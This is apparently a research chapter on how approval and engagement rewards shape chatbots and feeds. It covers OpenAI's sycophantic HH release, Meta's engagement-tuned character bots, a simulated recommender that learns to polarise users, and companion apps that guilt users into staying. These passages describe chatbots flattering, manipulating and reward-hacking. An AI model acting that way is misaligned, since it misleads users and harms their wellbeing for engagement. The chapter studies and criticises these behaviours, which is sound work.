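User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. The best account of that decision is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, and the company A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it.

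By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. Neither account indicates that return visits were part of the training reward, but they mattered when the company chose which version to release.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users with extravagant language. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

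OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It went with the metrics, which it later called the wrong decision.

The public reaction to HH was harsh. For example, when someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. However, the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the A/B test had sampled users more broadly. HH may have remained popular with most people, many of whom had no reason to suspect that its praise was insincere. If so, more A/B testing of the same kind wouldn't have caught the problem.

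The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

#### The harms to individuals

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

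It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to these cases. HH was the default for only a few days, while some of the crises lasted for weeks or months. GG was in use for much longer, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much user feedback shaped it. Other possible causes include the users' own circumstances and safeguards that OpenAI says can "degrade" in long conversations. Lawyers are disputing the causes in court. The evidence that approval rewards made the model more flattering is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they caused any particular death.

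#### The pressure to raise usage again

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the announcement linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

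A target for daily users affects which versions of a model look successful, even though it isn't a training reward. A less flattering version that loses 2% of its daily users would count as a failure by this measure, even if the people who left were better off. A company can also meet the target by making the product faster or cheaper.

### Meta: fifteen versions built for engagement

Meta set out to raise engagement from the start. Its product lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe how the company improved the underlying model between early 2024 and spring 2025. Meta developed seven versions before launching the product publicly in July 2024, then released eight more.

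Each cycle began with conversations from the current model. Trained annotators compared replies and picked the more engaging ones, and Meta fitted reward models to their choices. Meta then trained a new version, partly by having it imitate high-scoring replies and partly by reinforcement learning on single replies. A week-long A/B test compared the new version with the one already in use.

The table gives the results for the eight public versions. Breadth measures how regularly users engaged, and depth measures how much they engaged, counting only users who engaged at all. The win rates show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's. The first win rate uses conversations from real users, and the second uses conversations from Meta's internal testers.

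| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, real users | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

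Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, but their figures show six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Both gains exceeded the margin of error in only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14). The overall effect still looks large. If the changes compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74% over the eight releases, though week-long tests can't show whether the gains last.

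#### Why version 12 failed

The reward model rated version 12's replies to real users the best of any version's, but people used it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat win rates above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

The threshold has less support than they suggest. Versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, and both were among the most successful releases. They also write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did not. A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and no more than 6 for any other version. But any rule is tentative because there was only one failure to learn from.

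Version 12 failed for a different reason than OpenAI's HH. It exploited mistakes in the reward model, which predicted approval that real users didn't give in the A/B test. A more accurate reward model would have prevented this failure but not the one at OpenAI, because users in HH's A/B test did approve of it.

#### What Meta did with user signals

Meta also built models to predict five reactions from users: sending another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Two of them, continuing and thumbs-up, mostly matched the annotators' judgments about which versions were better, which made them look like good rewards.

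Reward models trained on users' thumbs-up clicks were easy to hack. Users often click thumbs-up on a friendly goodbye, so these models associated warmth with approval. A chatbot trained against them could raise its score by adding flattery anywhere, whether or not the user liked it. Nie and colleagues linked this bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

After version 12, Meta decided not to use these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. It now uses the two better ones only to help rank candidate replies, and trains the chatbot to imitate the top-ranked ones. This optimizes the chatbot less strongly for the predictions, since it can only copy the best of a limited set of replies and can't keep searching for ones that score higher. The goal is still engagement, because the annotators reward engaging replies and the A/B tests measure engagement.

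Correcting the reward may not be enough to remove an unwanted behavior either. In one experiment, Meta stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't directly raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might spread the same way, but they didn't test that.

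#### Were users better off?

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they report no measure of wellbeing or dependence. Their quality checks include reply length, refusals, preachiness and obedience to a character's instructions. The closest check to a wellbeing measure is the share of replies with a positive tone, which rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8. This measures the chatbot's tone rather than how users feel, and a flattering chatbot would score well on it.

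Some of the gains probably came from a better product. The share of test replies in which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Meta also fixed a fault that made characters answer Hindi speakers in English. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and version 10, which could send pictures unprompted, raised it by a further 2.1%. Few people would call any of this manipulation, although unprompted pictures could be a way to hold someone's attention.

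These improvements don't account for everything. Depth rose by 19.4% with version 13, but the published results can't show how much of that increase came from conversations people were glad to have had. Surveying a sample of users in each arm of the A/B tests some months later would have at least partly answered this.

### What companies now say about engagement

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for someone who returns with a new coding problem every day, but much weaker for someone who returns because they feel unable to cope without the chatbot.

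OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition barred models from pursuing revenue or upgrades for the company as goals of their own. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the model should say that the free one may be enough.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

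*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how users might respond if they had more information or time to think. For example, it can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email. But it mustn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is one answer to the problem of whose preferences count, since the user's more considered judgment affects the advice but the user as they are now still makes the choice.

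Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. Flattery is often a hard case because a nervous writer, for example, may need encouragement but also need to hear that the second chapter doesn't work.

A rule about how the model should behave is also different from a rule about what the company rewards. A model could have no goal of raising revenue and still keep habits that survived because they brought people back. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI released HH anyway, so the promises it made afterwards about testing may matter more than the Spec's new wording. OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.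 Constantin reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 edition of the Spec.

Nie and colleagues at Meta present their methods for raising engagement as a template for other developers. Their safeguards address safety violations, privacy and overfitting to the reward model. None sets a level of use above which more engagement would count as a bad result.

### Laws on companion chatbots

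New York and California were the first American states to regulate companion chatbots specifically. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember past conversations, ask about emotions unprompted and carry on conversations about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during a long session.

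California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

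An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The EU's proposed KIDS Act comes closer to it, since it would restrict designs likely to make children emotionally dependent.

As enacted, neither state's law limits which signals a company may use to train or select its chatbots. A reminder every three hours might help someone who has lost track of time, but most conversations end well before it appears. An operator could show every required notice and still release whichever version of its chatbot brought the most people back the next day.

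## Do engagement-ranked feeds change what people want?

Social media companies ranked posts by predicted clicks and replies long before anyone trained chatbots on approval, and independent researchers have tested the effects of these feeds on thousands of users. The best-known warning about them comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that a system rewarded for clicks does best by learning to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing people what they like. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so a feed could get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

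A feed can get more clicks from predictable users because it chooses what to show them. Suppose a moderate clicks on 25% of political posts from either side, while a partisan clicks on 40% of posts from their own side and 10% from the other. Both click on 25% of the posts in a balanced feed. But the feed can raise the partisan's rate to 40% by showing only their own side's posts, while the moderate's rate stays at 25% whatever mix it shows.

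Russell's claim is true of real feeds only if changing people brings in more clicks, a system can learn to change them, and some system has done so. Simulations can help test the first two conditions, but the third needs evidence from real users.

### Would it pay, and can a feed learn it?

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied feeds that use reinforcement learning. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement.

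They began with a causal influence diagram that includes opinions the system can't observe. In their example, Alice and Bob are students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. As in the feed diagram by Everitt and colleagues, these opinions lie on the causal path from posts to clicks.

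Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if changing users' opinions would increase the system's reward. They say a system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences and its training were otherwise the same. This second definition doesn't require the system to have intentions.

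In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and got a reward of 1 for every click. There were five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rose on average, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, and its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many clicks those posts got.

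With left-wing users, the recommender learned a strategy in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the users' leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few of them got clicks. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to the users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its suggestions didn't change centrists' opinions, and it showed them centrist posts. The same phases appeared with four types of user that weren't in its training.

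The recommender got more clicks by polarising the strong left user. Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If each right-wing post made the user 10% more likely to click on left-wing ones, seven would be enough to reach the limit. The recommender would then get about 18 clicks, 0.7 from the seven right-wing posts and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing posts that followed. If each right-wing post raised the chance by less than about 2.6% (from 40% to 41%), polarising this user wouldn't increase total clicks over 30 posts. Over 300 posts, an increase of 0.25% per right-wing post would be enough.

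So the answer depends on how easily people change and for how long, and Kasirzadeh and Evans had to choose both themselves. They based the direction of the effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. They say their version is greatly simplified. In the simulation, the change never fades, nothing else influences users, and nobody leaves because they dislike the posts.

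Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten suggestions and then stuck with whichever had got the most clicks per post. The rule earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training produced a recommender that tampered with users even though a less manipulative policy did about as well. But the rule's random phase also polarised partisans a little, by showing them some opposing posts. A recommender that never showed opposing posts would have been a better comparison for measuring what tampering added.

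The simulation uses basic Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best policy in a problem this small, a guarantee that commercial systems lack. The result therefore shows that a feed can learn to polarise people when doing so increases its reward, but not that real feeds do.

### Do feeds show people what they want to see?

A feed can serve people badly without changing them, as in the model of impulsive and considered preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested for this on Twitter in February 2023. The platform ranked tweets using predictions of behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet.

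For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet. The table gives the difference in answers between the ranked and recent tweets in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would move an answer from the middle to about the 59th percentile.

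| Users' answers | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, yet it picked political tweets that users wanted less than the ones in a plain list of recent posts.

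This is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but not that the ranking changed what they want. An angry tweet can attract replies from people whose views stay the same. The users also answered right after reading each tweet, and Milli and colleagues note that the shifts in feeling may not have lasted.

Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's stated wishes may therefore be a better guide to what they value and still lead to a more one-sided feed. There were only about 20 tweets per user to rank, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might avoid this.

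### Can a feed shift feelings?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on real feeds, run without the platform's help. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered the posts in their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

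After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds for a week, cutting their exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments had control groups whose feeds the extension did not alter.

People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that only just exclude zero. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness moved by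 about four or five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the final survey found no significant difference.

The experiment supports only half of Russell's argument. Posts changed how people felt, but the people whose feelings changed showed no significant differences in time spent on X, visits, likes or reposts. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. If hostility doesn't increase engagement, an engagement reward gives a feed no incentive to create it. But a week may be too short for habits to change, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

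### Can a feed shift lasting preferences?

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports two large experiments, carried out with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election, that found no such shift. The experiments moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a feed with the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed a lot. On Facebook, for example, they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Over three months, the switch did not significantly change how polarised they were, either in their opinions or in their feelings about the other party.

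Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably after up to three months, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The users also saw somewhat more from the other side without becoming more polarised, which is evidence against the assumption in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

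A likely weakness of both experiments is that they removed an algorithmic feed people had already used for years. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could see the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

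| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | −1.6 points |
| Share of policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | +0.9 points |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | −1.0 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +0.2 points |

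All the differences from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, people who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party didn't change. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

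Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who started using it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. If these people had switched back to the chronological feed, the share of posts they saw from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never left it. This could also explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since Facebook and Instagram users would have kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

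The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the evidence for persistence comes from comparing different people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from people who had kept the default, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the result.

The accounts people chose to follow were the closest these experiments came to measuring a lasting change in what people want to see, but even this measure is ambiguous. Someone who follows a new account may have acquired a new taste or found something they would always have liked. A system rewarded for engagement gets the same reward in either case.

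### Has any feed learned to do this?

None of these experiments shows that a feed learned to change people's preferences because doing so increased engagement. Showing this in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense would require comparing a platform's recommendations with those it would have learned if they had no effect on users' preferences. The findings have simpler explanations. Angry posts get immediate replies, which is enough for an engagement-based ranking to promote them. Gauthier and colleagues add that the political effects of X's algorithm may depend on what its owner wants, so they can't be attributed to engagement alone.

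Sceptics can also point to research that Milli and colleagues cite, which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through links from other sites or through channels they already subscribed to. Many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these videos step by step, but this was too simple.

Small effects on attitudes could still give a feed an incentive to polarise people. In the calculation for the simulated feed, tiny changes were enough for polarisation to increase the feed's reward over a few hundred suggestions, provided the changes lasted. Such small effects are hard to learn from noisy data, but a large platform has far more data than any of these researchers. Facebook alone had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020.

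The experiments were too short to rule out either view. Effects might build up over years, or people might get used to a feed and return to their earlier opinions. Experiments on individuals also miss changes that affect everyone at once. For instance, if a ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and these would also appear in the control group's chronological feeds.

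### Rewards for longer-term engagement

Platforms have their own reasons to optimize for more than the next click, as YouTube did to reduce clickbait. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account of one attempt at Pinterest, where people collect images for things like recipes and home decoration. They explain that return visits are hard to reward directly because they happen late, there are few of them, and it is unclear which earlier recommendation led to them.

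The company's engineers therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicted more regular use later. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week, about 4% of whom then became active on at least three days a week. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were good signs. Skimming many topics was a bad sign once the engineers accounted for how much people had seen. They added three rewards based on these findings:

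- Deeper sessions: a recommendation gets credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later ones.
- Shallow views: a recommendation loses credit if the user opens an image, leaves almost immediately and does nothing else of value afterwards. The limit is one second for regular users and half a second for others.
- New interests: training gives double weight to images that a user engages with and that are unlike all their established interests.

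In tests on the home feed, each reward produced a small gain. The first increased "successful sessions" by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The penalty for shallow views increased time spent in the app by 0.35%, and people hid or reported fewer images. The reward for new interests raised the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more interests by 0.18%.

These rewards can serve users better than clicks do. People open a misleading image and then abandon it, so the penalty discourages clickbait. Someone who saves a recipe probably expects to use it, and a reward for new interests can stop a feed from narrowing to whatever a person liked last month. But Pinterest's main success metrics all measure use of the platform. It counts a session as successful if the user saves, searches for or even just opens something. Wang and colleagues also found that people came back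 sooner after longer sessions, though they acknowledge this is only a correlation.

The same rewards can strengthen the incentive to influence users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that optimising over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating these shifts before the system is released and perhaps penalising them. At Pinterest, a reward for later saves favours recommendations that make users keener on what comes next, whether by showing them something useful or by making them restless for more.

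Pinterest's reward for new interests goes further, because it is meant to broaden what people engage with. Many users would be glad to discover gardening, but the reward would be the same if they became interested in expensive cosmetic treatments because they had started to feel worse about their looks. Nothing in the published results suggests that Pinterest's system creates interests in this way, and the company avoided reinforcement learning, partly because it is hard to run at that scale. The system's training data match each recommendation with what the user did during the rest of that day, which limits how much the training can reward slow influence. But the tests used to choose which rewards to keep lasted three or four weeks, so they could still select for influence that takes longer than a day.

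## Do people approve of the answers that harm them?

A reward based on approval or engagement is dangerous only if harmful replies earn higher rewards than good ones. Experiments with simulated users can't show whether this happens, because researchers decide in advance what those users like. Several teams have therefore given real people replies that varied in how flattering they were, and compared how people rated the replies with how the replies affected them.

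### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people, which appears to mean 48 percentage points (about 87% compared with 39%). On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

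These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice questions. The verdicts on Reddit posts may also be unstable. Dana Calacci, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, says that changing a post's pronouns or tone can reverse a model's advice.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed ratings on a 7-point scale, compared with the critical ones.

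| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

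After critical replies, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more, but didn't change how much it swayed their judgment. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The sycophantic chatbot's advantage in ratings is modest. Judging from the margin of error, a random quality rating of the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. If raters chose sycophantic replies over critical ones at that rate, RLHF with an optimisation strength of 5 would still raise the share of sycophantic replies from 30% to about 73%.

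It is less certain how harmful the advice was. In the imagined conflicts, other people had agreed that the participant was in the wrong, but the participant had nothing at stake. The live chats were about real conflicts, but nobody had judged who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they did later.

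They had no neutral chatbot for comparison either, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that the harm from a single chat is smaller when it is compared with neutral advice rather than criticism.

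People still preferred the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

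### How users rate real conversations

Laboratory chats can't show how often harmful replies occur in ordinary use. To study this, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, they counted confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against them as severe potential for distorted beliefs.

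One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, so the rates are rough estimates.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to validate what users already thought, and many users asked for this.

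The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people rate chats about relationships more generously.

This is the most direct evidence that real approval signals can favour harmful replies, but it is a correlation. Someone who wants validation may readily give a thumbs-up to anything friendly, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings also cover whole conversations, which may contain good advice as well as bad.

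A company's reward model doesn't necessarily follow this pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't strongly favour them, but it also did little to discourage them.

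### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to try to keep them from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times per app, each time chatting for four turns and then saying goodbye.

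Two of the researchers classified the replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user talking. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, did this.

The audit doesn't show that the apps learned these replies from engagement rewards. Chai, which had described choosing replies that keep users talking, had the lowest share of the five. The apps may also have learned such lines from fiction.

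In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and people could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange, imagined being the user and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
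|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer, though even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, matches the increase in messages, while time rose about sixfold. People stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many kept replying only out of politeness.

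An engagement reward would count all of these extra messages as success. Companies lose money when users leave, which would discourage the clingy and coercive replies because they made people want to quit. But the most effective tactic, hinting at something left unsaid, didn't significantly increase the wish to quit, so a company that optimised for both long chats and loyal users could still end up using it. De Freitas and colleagues measured this wish after one exchange in an imagined scenario, so someone who meets the same tactic every evening may react differently.

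### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

The longest-running worry about engagement is that people who spend more time with a chatbot end up worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a type of chat (text, neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

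Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable participants had been at the start, but they didn't assign the amount of time each person spent, so the link could run the other way. For example, a breakup in the second week could make someone lonelier and also give them more to talk about. That person would finish the month lonelier and with more minutes of use even if the chatbot had no effect.

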